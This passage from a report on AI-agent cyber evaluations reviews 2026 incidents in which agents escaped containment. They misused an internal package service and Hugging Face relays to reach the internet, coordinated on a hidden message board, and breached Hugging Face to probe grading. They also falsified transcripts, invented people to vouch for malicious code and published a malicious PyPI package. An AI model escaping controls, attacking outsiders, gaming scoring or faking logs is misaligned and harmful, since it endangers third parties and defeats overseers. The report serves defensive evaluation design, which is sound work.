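By 26 May, AI agents had also found a flaw that let them make Artifactory contact outside addresses for them. This is transitive access, which means reaching a forbidden destination through a permitted service. A firewall around the containers cannot prevent it, because the service makes the forbidden connection from outside the firewall.

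On the same day, AI agents in an unrelated workload misused another permitted path. OpenAI let agents in some tests read websites through a web cache with central rules. These agents used login tokens that people had accidentally exposed online to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They then sent other web requests through the relay. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but the incident shows that a permitted website can give agents access to other sites if it runs programs for its users.

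### Warnings in June and July

The tests behind the July intrusion used ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters against misuse. On 26 June, agents in one of these tests gained administrator rights over the package service.

The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the AI agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for each other and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and the activity continued for another week.

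Late on 4 July, the AI agents used Artifactory so heavily that it became unavailable. Responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of an administrator-level compromise, and took the service offline. OpenAI then set up a fresh copy, removed the shared login, blocked functions with known flaws and restricted the requests agents could make. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

These repairs held for less than two days. The new copy came online early on 6 July, and AI agents reached the internet through it again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the agents could still reach the service and the service could still reach the internet, so one more unknown flaw was enough to let them through. On 9 July, an agent that had broken out of its container tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt,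 and the agent went through Artifactory instead.

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond faster. An internal team saw both the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance. The company had detected the problem several times, but the information had not reached anyone who would stop the tests.

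### The intrusion into Hugging Face

By Wijk and colleagues' count, about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They used credentials that people had exposed online, together with flaws in the platform, to run commands on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories.

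The AI agents also took over an internet-facing application that another company's customer was running on rented servers. They used it as a relay because it was more flexible than Artifactory. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a narrow permitted path will keep an AI agent's access narrow, since the agent may use that path to gain control of a machine with full internet access.

Unsolvable tasks contributed to the attack. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks were not solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many of the AI agents worked out how to produce the correct answers without carrying out the required attack, but they expected the scoring system to check their method, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.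 An evaluator could hardly have predicted from the task that Hugging Face would become a target.

OpenAI's monitoring did not end the attack. Many of the AI agents stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

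At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the AI agents had stored on an outside service, and the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, which they warn may have introduced errors. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from their review, so the explanation of why the controls failed comes mainly from OpenAI. The company hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings.

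OpenAI had another containment failure on 20 September, after it began tightening outbound access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an AI agent in a training run got past a filter on name lookups and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. Such a filter also needs a firewall to block the connection itself.

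### AISI's open internet

AISI's incident happened while it was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. AISI had isolated the AI agents from its own systems, and none of them tried to break that isolation. In 10 of the runs, however, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

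Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures are poor estimates of how often each model would do this again, because the runs influenced one another. One AI agent left instructions, accounts and files on the code-hosting site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. GitHub thus linked runs that were supposed to be separate, as the package service had at OpenAI.

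In several runs, an error in the task instructions also led the AI agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the intended scope. AISI does not consider this a full explanation, because in some runs the agent behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave outside people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the alarm came only on the morning of 28 July, from AISI's general security monitoring rather than from anyone watching the test. The monitoring had flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the AI agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

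The AI agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Its direct traffic to GitHub would have been much harder to distinguish from the downloads AISI had allowed, so an agent that avoided Tor might have continued longer. An allow-list limited to the vendor cloud would block Tor, and any attempt to use it would stand out in the log. But misuse of the permitted vendor connection would be as hard to notice as the GitHub traffic was.

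### Anthropic's connected test networks

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 past test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents across six runs. All three involved test networks supplied by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

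Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

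The initial search missed some runs. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs. It discovered this incident only in August, while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its security tests. A first automated pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed these and found no further case of similar severity.

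Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic's total includes every run that might have had internet access, and Anthropic does not say how many did, so this is not the rate at which AI agents misuse an open connection. At AISI, where every run was connected, 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, involved unsanctioned actions. Neither figure is a sound estimate for a range whose only outside connection is to a security vendor.

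Anthropic also changed its view of the models' behaviour. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had treated real systems as part of a simulation. It now says it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. In one experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model's actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Telling an AI agent that it is offline therefore does not replace disconnecting it, and may give it a reason to ignore signs that its targets are real.

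The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the cause of the incidents was not a model deciding to break out. This is correct about the network, which was already open. Anthropic also believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, though it now judges the models' behaviour more harshly.

Irregular said it had made internet access available unintentionally, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. The company attributed the clash between the fictional and real company names to "human oversight". It usually checks for such clashes. Irregular promised a longer technical paper and argued that controlled internet access is sometimes necessary for realistic tests.

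Irregular's argument resembles the case for connecting a sensor to its vendor. The incidents do not refute Irregular's argument, because nobody had intended to provide access, let alone control that access. But they show that a specialist company and a leading AI developer can both be wrong about whether a test network is connected.

METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November 2026 report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate from that investigation. The available explanation of the connection error comes from the two companies that made the error.

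### Detection and response times

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator meant to close | Direct internet access | Access to AISI's own systems | All internet access |
| What was open | A package service that could reach the internet | The internet, deliberately | The internet, by mistake |
| What led to the discovery | An alert about unusual activity in the package service | An alert about Tor traffic | A search of old transcripts |
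| Time from first outside access or action to discovery | About 11 days, counting from 8 July | Up to 3 days | About 3 months for the earliest July finding; about 7 months for the January incident |
| Time from discovery to stopping tests | About 5.5 hours to begin | Within 1 hour | Same day |

(OpenAI's figure would be about eight weeks if counted from the first internet access through the package service, on 26 May.)

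The evaluators stopped the tests within a day of taking an alert or finding seriously, but discovery took far longer. Several runs like those on Zero Energy could finish during a three-day delay. The AI agents in Anthropic's incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours per run, so staff would have had time to intervene if they had been watching.

AI agents can do serious damage in the few hours between an alert and a shutdown. At 14:43 on 19 July, less than three hours after the alert at OpenAI, AI agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the company's cloud-based secret store. About an hour later, they took full control of a machine that hosted the package service. OpenAI's responders did not yet know what they were dealing with, but pausing the agents during the investigation might have prevented both actions.

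Both developers have since tested whether newer monitoring would have helped. OpenAI says its current system, which checks the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's monitors of written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. Both companies tested their monitors on incidents they already understood, so these results probably overstate how well the monitors would detect something new.

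Evaluators also can't fully trust the records of what an AI agent did. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which the agent had falsified the record of a command or its output. These falsifications were small tests of the technique. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs Wijk and colleagues found in transcripts OpenAI gave them. The disagreement is another reason to compare transcripts with separately stored network logs.

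### How far the cases apply to a vendor cloud

Neither AISI nor Anthropic was using an allow-list to confine the AI agents, so their incidents are not evidence that allow-lists fail. A working allow-list limited to a security vendor would have blocked direct connections to GitHub, PyPI and the companies that the agents attacked. In both cases, it would have been a large improvement over an open internet connection.

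OpenAI's package service is the closest comparison. Like a vendor cloud, it was a trusted intermediary that the evaluator permitted because the tests needed it. It accepted data from machines controlled by an AI agent, and it could open connections that those machines could not. The agent could therefore get out by misusing the service, even if the firewall's rules were correct.

Unlike a package service, a cloud verdict service isn't designed to fetch outside material on request, so an AI agent would probably need to find a serious flaw in it to reach the internet through it. Detonation, in which the vendor runs a program on its own analysis machines, may be riskier. The AI agent may have written the program, and the evaluator usually can't inspect those machines to find out whether the program can contact the internet.

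AI agents would also find it harder to exchange messages through a sensor's connection to its vendor. OpenAI's agents could both write to the package service and read what others had written. A sensor receives little from its vendor that came from other machines, so an agent on one monitored machine would not normally see records from another. It could see them if it gained access to the vendor's web console, which displays records from the whole tenant.

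An AI agent can also exploit material that earlier runs left in a shared service. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier AI agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. A vendor tenant also keeps data between runs, such as the old alerts in Prinos and Brush's lab, but an AI agent should not be able to retrieve that data through a sensor's ordinary connection.

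The vendor may defend its service better than OpenAI defended an internal package repository, since a security vendor expects to receive hostile files every day. However, OpenAI could shut down its package service, examine the storage and rebuild it within about a day. An evaluator can disconnect the range from a vendor cloud but cannot inspect or rebuild the cloud, and would depend on the vendor to find out what happened there. A compromise could also harm other customers, because the vendor may use the same systems to send commands to their machines. These three cases can't show which of these differences matters more.

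On 19 July, the AI agents read secrets at OpenAI that included sensor credentials for the company's monitoring tool. This was the closest they came to a security vendor's connection. OpenAI does not report that they used these credentials, so this was not a failure of a vendor path. But an AI agent collecting credentials may obtain the sensor's too, which could defeat a filter based on sensor identity.

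Anthropic's mistake could happen on any range, because it came from a setting that nobody had verified. It may be easier to make with selective egress. A simple test can find the fault on a sealed range, where no outside connection should succeed. A range with a vendor connection is meant to allow some outside connections, so the evaluator has to establish that each one goes only where it should. For Defender, that test would have to cover details such as its separate proxy settings and its possible fallback to a direct connection.

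The scale of OpenAI's tests also limits the comparison. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of AI agents, many of which ran for days. Only a small minority found the message board, but within a few hours of one agent starting it, more than 50 others joined and shared what they learned. A single AI agent on a range has fewer chances to find a flaw and no other agents to help it. Running many agents at once, or letting one run's traces survive into the next, removes some of that difference.

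There is also no way to calculate a failure rate from these cases, because organisations publish reports when containment fails but rarely count the permitted paths that stayed secure. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as AI agents become more capable. That concern applies more strongly to OpenAI's case than to Anthropic's, because Anthropic could have prevented its incidents by disconnecting the machines and checking that they were offline. An evaluator who needs a live service for the test can't remove the path, so containment depends partly on how well that service withstands an AI agent skilled at finding flaws.

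## Controlling what the vendor receives and shares

Even if a filtered path keeps the AI agent from escaping the range, the sensor will still send the agent's tools to the vendor through it. The evaluator can limit what the sensor sends but has much less control over what the vendor does with it. Each time a tool is shared, more people can see it and it becomes harder to recall.

### From fingerprint query to detection rule

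Suppose again that an AI agent writes a new program to collect passwords. Microsoft says the sensor's query to the vendor cloud can include, besides details of the file, the system functions the program called, any code it injected into other processes, and the machine's geographical location. Some of the file hashes in the query match similar files as well as identical ones, so the vendor may recognise a later version of the tool without receiving a copy. Microsoft also says that the metadata contains no personal data and that it hashes details such as file names. That protects the machine's user, but the vendor still learns that a new program exists, where it ran and roughly what it did.

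Behaviour records can reveal the tool itself. AI agents do much of their work with short scripts and single commands, and a sensor that records the full text of a command sends the vendor a working copy. Sample submission settings apply to files, so they would not prevent this.

If the sensor uploads the program for detonation, the vendor has a copy that its analysts may be able to open. If the program proves malicious, the vendor can write a detection rule and send it to all its customers. Outsiders can then study the rule, which describes something that identifies the program but doesn't contain the program itself. Kaspersky's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* notes that researchers, competitors and companies that develop attacks regularly take Kaspersky's rules apart.

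| Step | Who can see the tool or its traces | What the evaluator can recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint query | The vendor | Probably nothing |
| Behaviour records | The vendor and anyone with access to the tenant's console | Stored records, if the vendor's terms allow deletion |
| Sample submission | The vendor's systems and perhaps its analysts | The stored copy, if the vendor agrees to delete it |
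| Detonation | The same, plus any outside address the program contacts | The stored copy, but nothing the program has sent out |
| Detection rule | Customers who receive the rule and anyone who takes it apart | Nothing reliable, even if the vendor withdraws the rule |
| Exchange with other vendors | Every recipient, and perhaps the recipients' customers | Nothing reliable |

(These entries are inferences from how the products work. A particular vendor's contract may be stricter or looser.)

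### A scanner that ran an AI-written package

Running an unknown tool can also put a security company's own systems at risk. One company lost credentials when its scanner, which routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware, ran the package that Mythos 5 had published on PyPI.

Anthropic believes that the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. When the scanner installed this one, the hidden code ran and sent the company's credentials to a collection point that Mythos 5 had set up. Mythos 5 then used the credentials to reach more of the company's systems. It had not chosen the company as a target and did not know the company existed. It assumed the scanners that installed its package were scripted parts of the exercise.

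PyPI's security systems removed the package, which stopped new installations but could not undo what the code had already done on 15 systems. According to Anthropic, the affected organisations had not detected the activity themselves.

The package reached the scanner through a public registry, not a sensor, so the case is weak evidence about sample submission. A vendor has good reason to treat a file from a sensor as hostile and may isolate it far better than this scanner isolated its packages. Still, the evaluator should ask the vendor whether its detonation machines can connect to the internet and whether they hold credentials that work elsewhere. If the vendor won't answer, the evaluator has to assume that an uploaded tool could do harm there.

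### What VirusTotal shares

An AI-written attack tool can also spread from one security company to many. VirusTotal, an online service, checks submitted files with more than 70 antivirus scanners. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the companies behind the scanners receive the results and use them to improve their products. VirusTotal may also share a file's contents with its premium customers, who can search the collection for harmful files to study. The tool could therefore reach hundreds of people the evaluator doesn't know.

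VirusTotal's *Terms of Service* (2021), which the company now labels historic, gave VirusTotal and those it works with an irrevocable licence to use and distribute whatever a user uploaded. Under those terms, VirusTotal generally did not remove samples, with exceptions such as illegal content. They also barred users from testing antivirus products through the service and from submitting files covered by US arms-export rules. An evaluator who handles government tools should look for similar clauses in the current terms.

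VirusTotal offers a contact form for confidential files uploaded by mistake and says it will do everything it can to preserve privacy. Even prompt deletion would not remove copies that customers had already downloaded.

VirusTotal also sells a scanning service that doesn't share files. According to VirusTotal's *Private Scanning*, the service keeps files on VirusTotal's own systems, usually deletes them after 24 hours, and lets the owner delete them sooner. The customer can decide whether a file has internet access during detonation. But the reports contain no antivirus verdicts, so they can show what a tool does but not which products would catch it. A file also stops being private if anyone uploads a copy to the standard service.

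A security vendor may share files on its servers with VirusTotal, depending on its arrangements with other companies. Microsoft's page on sample submission gives no terms for such arrangements. The evaluator's own staff may be more likely to send a tool to VirusTotal, by uploading it to see which products recognise it.

### How a university prototype became "AI-powered ransomware"

An upload of this kind led to the PromptLock announcement in 2025. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) presents a version in which a language model plans and carries out the attack. The program contains plain-language instructions that the model turns into malicious code when the program runs, so the code differs each time.

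The New York University researchers uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal during final testing, as Raz confirmed in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. The security company ESET found it there on 25 August, according to ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025). ESET did not know where it came from, named it PromptLock, and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. The researchers submitted their paper on 28 August. On 3 September, ESET (2025) added a note that the researchers had contacted it and that their prototype closely resembled the samples.

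Accounts of ESET's mistake differ. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that ESET judged the files to be functional ransomware made by criminals. ESET's announcement says that nobody had seen PromptLock in real attacks and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. ThaiCERT's summary from 28 August gives the same account of ESET's view, so ESET did not add this caution after learning the truth. ESET did not know where the files came from, and iTnews reports that the researchers had not clearly marked the upload as academic. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned the origin two days after its announcement. ESET's note has a later date, which is consistent with this if the company took a few days to update its page.

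By then ESET had published hashes and detection names for seven samples. It stood by its description of PromptLock as the first known case. Raz told CyberScoop that the upload was "a stroke of luck" because it got people discussing defences against a program that, he said, no major antivirus product had detected. His team still withheld scripts, requests to the model and behavioural data that attackers might have used. An evaluator testing an unreleased model might be much less happy with the same publicity. A label with a contact address would at least have let ESET ask before publishing.

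### Kaspersky and the US intelligence tools

Kaspersky's case is closer to an evaluator's situation because a security product uploaded the files as part of its ordinary operation. In 2014, the company's antivirus software collected US National Security Agency (NSA) hacking tools from an agency employee's home computer. American newspapers reported this in October 2017. Satter (2017), in *Kaspersky*, reports that the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, then confirmed the upload but called it an accident.

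According to Kaspersky, its analysts were investigating a hacking group that others later linked to the NSA. The analysts' detection rules matched 37 files on the computer, and the software automatically uploaded them. One was an archive that contained malware, what looked like its source code, and four Word documents with classification markings. No rule had matched the documents, but they were uploaded because they were in the archive.

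An analyst reported the archive to Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered it deleted. The company says it kept only the malware and found no sign that the information had left its network. It also found that the employee had installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office with a backdoor, so someone else could have taken the files directly from the computer.

Unnamed current and former officials gave a different account in Anchorage Daily News' *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017). They said Israeli intelligence had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian government hackers use the company's software to search computers around the world for the code names of US intelligence programmes. Israel reportedly gave the NSA screenshots and other evidence. The Russian operation reportedly stole the employee's classified documents. The article does not establish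 whether Kaspersky knew, since Russian intelligence might have exploited the software or infiltrated the company without its leaders' knowledge. Kaspersky denied knowing about the operation or being involved in it.

The public evidence does not settle the matter. The officials' proof is secret, and Kaspersky investigated itself, although it says it used analysts of non-Russian origin who worked outside Russia. Fortune (2017) reports that Kaspersky denied searching for keywords. While investigating, the company found a 2015 rule containing the word "secret", which an analyst had written to catch malware that looked for secret files. It suggested that a spy watching the analyst's screen could have misunderstood the rule. Eugene Kaspersky would not tell Satter whether he had informed the US authorities about the upload.

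The employee's conviction doesn't decide between the accounts either. Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* connects the case to Nghia Hoang Pho, whom a court sentenced to 66 months in prison for keeping classified material at home. UPI (2018) quotes a US official as saying that Pho's actions had made some intelligence capabilities unusable, but Pho kept such material for almost five years, and it could have leaked in ways other than the upload.

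In 2024, the US government banned the sale of Kaspersky's products in the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) bases the ban on what the Russian government could do through the company, rather than on a finding about 2014. Kaspersky argued that its staff in Russia could see only data that was aggregated or did not identify a person. The bureau replied that these restrictions were internal policies, which the company's leaders could change at will. It added that Kaspersky could change daily which files its software flagged for collection.

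Even if Kaspersky's account is entirely correct, a rule that matches one malicious file can send the vendor everything packed with it. An AI agent may put its tools in an archive with stolen passwords, notes on the test or material that identifies the model, so the only secrets on a monitored machine should be those created for the exercise. If the officials are right, a vendor's promises may also fail because a government compels or infiltrates the vendor. An evaluator who tests for one government should therefore consider which other governments have power over the vendor.

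### Three upload routes in Defender

Because Defender's combined domain carries uploads and verdicts together, the evaluator has to control uploads mainly through the product's settings. Its antivirus software offers four choices:

| Setting | What leaves the range | Cost or complication |
|---|---|---|
| Send safe samples automatically (default) | Programs and scripts; the software asks before it sends files likely to contain personal data | The vendor receives the usual forms of an attack tool |
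| Always prompt | Files that the machine's user agrees to send | Unavailable on macOS and Linux; in a range, the user may be the AI agent |
| Send all samples automatically | Every file the cloud requests, including macros in Word documents | The most disclosure, though Microsoft says it gives better security; unavailable on macOS |
| Do not send | Metadata only | No block at first sight, the feature that holds a new file while the cloud analyses it |

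"Do not send" reduces disclosure most, but it removes the defence most likely to stop a program that the AI agent has just written. The defender may then catch the program only after it starts, or not at all. This loss matters a great deal if the agent builds its own tools, as the models did on Zero Energy, but little if it relies on stolen passwords and built-in Windows tools, since there may be no new file to hold back.

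The setting also covers only one of the three upload routes that Microsoft describes. Staff can request a file from a machine through the web console unless the customer changes a separate setting. Automated investigations can also collect suspicious files, which the customer can turn off in the console or limit by file type. Microsoft warns that customers can easily confuse this console setting with the antivirus one. An evaluator who has promised that no files will leave needs to check all three routes.

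The AI agent may try to change these settings once it has administrator rights, for example to stop the cloud from examining its next tool. Microsoft offers tamper protection against such changes. Comparing the settings before and after each run will show whether the protection worked.

### Separate tenants and agreements with the vendor

A separate tenant stops the evaluator's other staff from seeing the range's alerts and files, and keeps their data out of the range. The evaluator then needs another licence and has another console to secure. With Microsoft, the evaluator also has to choose where to store samples, and for how long, when first setting up the product.

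A tenant separates one customer's data from another's, but the vendor can still analyse an uploaded tool and send a detection rule to all its customers. Creating a new tenant for each run would remove old alerts, but the vendor would still know about the tools. The evaluator needs the vendor's agreement to limit this analysis and sharing.

AMTSO expects testers and vendors to build some trust, with formal non-disclosure agreements where necessary. It suggests that vendors may need to know a test's design and timing so that they keep full logs and do not mistake its unusual activity for bad data. An agreement for testing AI agents should also specify who at the vendor may open a sample, whether detonation machines have internet access, which other companies may receive the sample, and when the vendor will delete it. It should name a person the vendor can call before announcing a discovery.

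Detection rules are the hardest item to negotiate. If the vendor holds back every new verdict until the test ends, verdicts from one run can't help the product detect the same tools in the next. But customers normally benefit from new verdicts within the same attack, as Microsoft's customers did with Bad Rabbit, so holding them back would remove this protection from the fourth or fifth machine that the AI agent reaches. It would be better for the vendor to apply new verdicts within the range's tenant during a run and clear them before the next one, if its systems can do that.

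An advance agreement may also make the test less realistic. A vendor that knows which tenant belongs to the evaluator could watch it more closely or adjust the product for it, even with good intentions. The evaluator can reduce this risk by dealing with a small group at the vendor and asking them not to tell the people who write detection rules, but would usually have to take the vendor's word that they complied.

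### When a new rule arrives between runs

Suppose an evaluator runs the same AI agent 50 times against a connected product. In the first 10 runs, the product detects the agent's main tool twice (20%). The vendor then ships a rule based on the uploaded samples, and the product detects the tool in 36 of the remaining 40 runs (90%). The overall detection rate is 38 out of 50, or 76%.

The 76% depends on when the rule arrived, so it doesn't describe a company's protection either before or after that point. A company that encounters the tool when it is new has roughly the protection of the first 10 runs, and one that encounters it later has roughly that of the last 40. If the rule had arrived after 40 runs instead, with the same detection rates before and after, the product would have detected the tool in 8 of the first 40 runs and 9 of the last 10, or 34% overall.

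A new rule would also distort a comparison between two AI agents if one ran before the rule took effect and the other ran after. The product might catch the later agent only because its tools resembled those the vendor had already seen.

Reporting the two periods separately still leaves the early detection rate uncertain, because two detections in 10 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%. More early runs would narrow that range, but each run gives the vendor another chance to learn to recognize the tool. The evaluator can start many runs at once, as AMTSO recommends for products, but a 15-hour attack is long enough for the vendor to send a new detection rule before it ends.

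The evaluator also has to detect when a new rule has arrived. One way is to keep a copy of every tool and scan the copies each day on a disconnected machine with that day's updates. If the scan flags a tool that it passed the day before, the local patterns or models have changed, and runs from before and after the change belong in separate groups. The scan would miss a verdict that exists only in the vendor's cloud, so the evaluator should also ask the vendor when it issued its verdicts.

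A rule may make less difference if the AI agent writes different code every time. Raz and colleagues designed their prototype to vary in this way, so the vendor can learn little about the next file from any single one. The vendor can still learn from behaviour that stays the same, such as the way the tools reach stored passwords, so the evaluator can't assume that new code keeps the runs independent.

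### Sharing the tools or withholding them

Defenders can gain a lot from an evaluator's tools. If an AI agent finds a technique that no product detects, criminals with a similar model may find it too, and a vendor that has seen the technique can prepare. VirusTotal justifies its sharing this way, and it encourages even customers of its private service to upload malicious files to the shared collection. PromptLock partly supports the argument, since ESET assigned detection names to the samples within days. But a detection rule for one sample may do little against tools that differ each time, so a description of the behaviour could be more useful than the file.

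Unpatched software flaws are the best reason to withhold a tool. If the tool exploits a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, anyone who receives the file can learn how to exploit it, while a rule in one security product protects only that product's customers. The maker should hear about the flaw first and have time to fix it. Automatic sample submission can prevent this, because the sensor can upload the tool minutes after the AI agent writes it, before the evaluator knows what it exploits.

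Developers and governments may also want to keep a model's abilities secret. A tool written by an unreleased model shows its recipients some of what the model can do, and some security vendors, including Microsoft, build their own AI models. The case for secrecy is weaker once the model is public, because attackers can then produce similar tools and secrecy mostly hurts defenders. Before release, disclosure to a few vendors under an agreement could give their customers a head start.

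Sharing also causes false alarms. Security companies may spend days investigating a research tool as if criminals had made it, and may warn the public about it. Detection rules for rare tools can also flag harmless software. Kaspersky says that some of the silent test rules it used to hunt for the NSA's tools produced many false positives. One of these rules matched 1,472,919 times in September 2014. An AI agent's script may closely resemble scripts administrators use every day, so a hasty rule for it could block ordinary work in many companies.

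Withholding the tools during the test and disclosing selected ones afterwards is usually better than letting the sensor's automatic uploads determine what the vendor receives. It prevents the product from being updated to recognize the tools while the evaluator is measuring detection, and it gives staff time to examine each one. Staff report a tool that exploits an unknown flaw to the software's maker. They send a new technique to security vendors, labeled as research and with a contact address. Common tools that the AI agent merely downloaded need no disclosure.

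Uploads have to stay off during the test, which weakens detection. The evaluator can recover some of the lost detection by running the test in two stages. In the first stage, the evaluator turns uploads off and completes every run that depends on unfamiliar tools. In the second, the evaluator removes any tool that must stay secret, restores the product's default settings and runs the attack again. Contamination can't affect the earlier results at that point. However, if the AI agent writes its tools from scratch in the second stage, the evaluator can't remove a secret one beforehand and has to use a scripted replay or accept the disclosure.

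Withholding details about a tool makes no sense once it has left the range, because outsiders need enough information to find and remove it, even if that reveals what the model can do. Anthropic gave PyPI the identifying details of Mythos 5's package and began contacting the three affected organisations on 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents.

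## Choosing, checking and reporting the network setting

An evaluator still has to decide whether to open a vendor connection after working out what it would add, what it would expose and how to filter it. Since the summer of 2026, several organisations have published rules on outside connections, and these rules differ considerably in how they would treat a sensor's link to its vendor.

### Rules published since the incidents

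The strictest rule comes from OpenAI, which says technical controls now bar its high-risk or untrusted workloads from both direct and transitive internet access. Those workloads may use only a service that holds cached internet content, and only when a specific task needs it. Other research workloads may also fetch live pages through this service, case by case. A vendor cloud is an outside service, so the rule, read literally, would forbid a live sensor connection in a test of a high-risk AI agent. The cached service can't replace the vendor cloud, because it holds only content saved earlier and the sensor needs verdicts on new files.

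In October OpenAI extended its restrictions to training. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company's most advanced models will no longer have internet access while they train. But OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

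The closest published evidence on a sensor's link to its vendor comes from OpenAI. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the Hugging Face incident, the company kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, then set AI agents to attack them. The agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened its network restrictions.

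A security sensor also sends records out and proves its identity to a server, so the finding is a reason not to trust a network path just because its purpose is routine. We can't use it to estimate the chance of failure in an ordinary run, because OpenAI told these agents to find a way out and spent hundreds of billions of tokens on the search. Every hundred billion tokens equals about 1,370 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

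Internet access used to be standard in AISI's cyber tests, but AISI now decides case by case and requires staff to justify it. This policy would allow a vendor connection if the evaluator can show that the test needs one. AISI is also building fine-grained network controls into its ranges, as it had already done in its other evaluations. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident, and on 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its testing, having completed a first phase of changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

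In July, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to pre-release testing against its risks, but it did not propose an answer. TechCentral.ie reports that the company has since disabled live web access for its internal evaluations.

The Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. The guidance covers tests in which an AI agent has tools, credentials or network access, or in which the evaluator has reduced the model's safeguards. It advises organisations to work out beforehand how the agent could misuse that access, to use short-lived credentials, to rehearse an emergency shutdown, and not to rely only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. It is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, which makes sense because a network engineer is poorly placed to accept a risk on behalf of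 third parties.

### The dispute over outside connections

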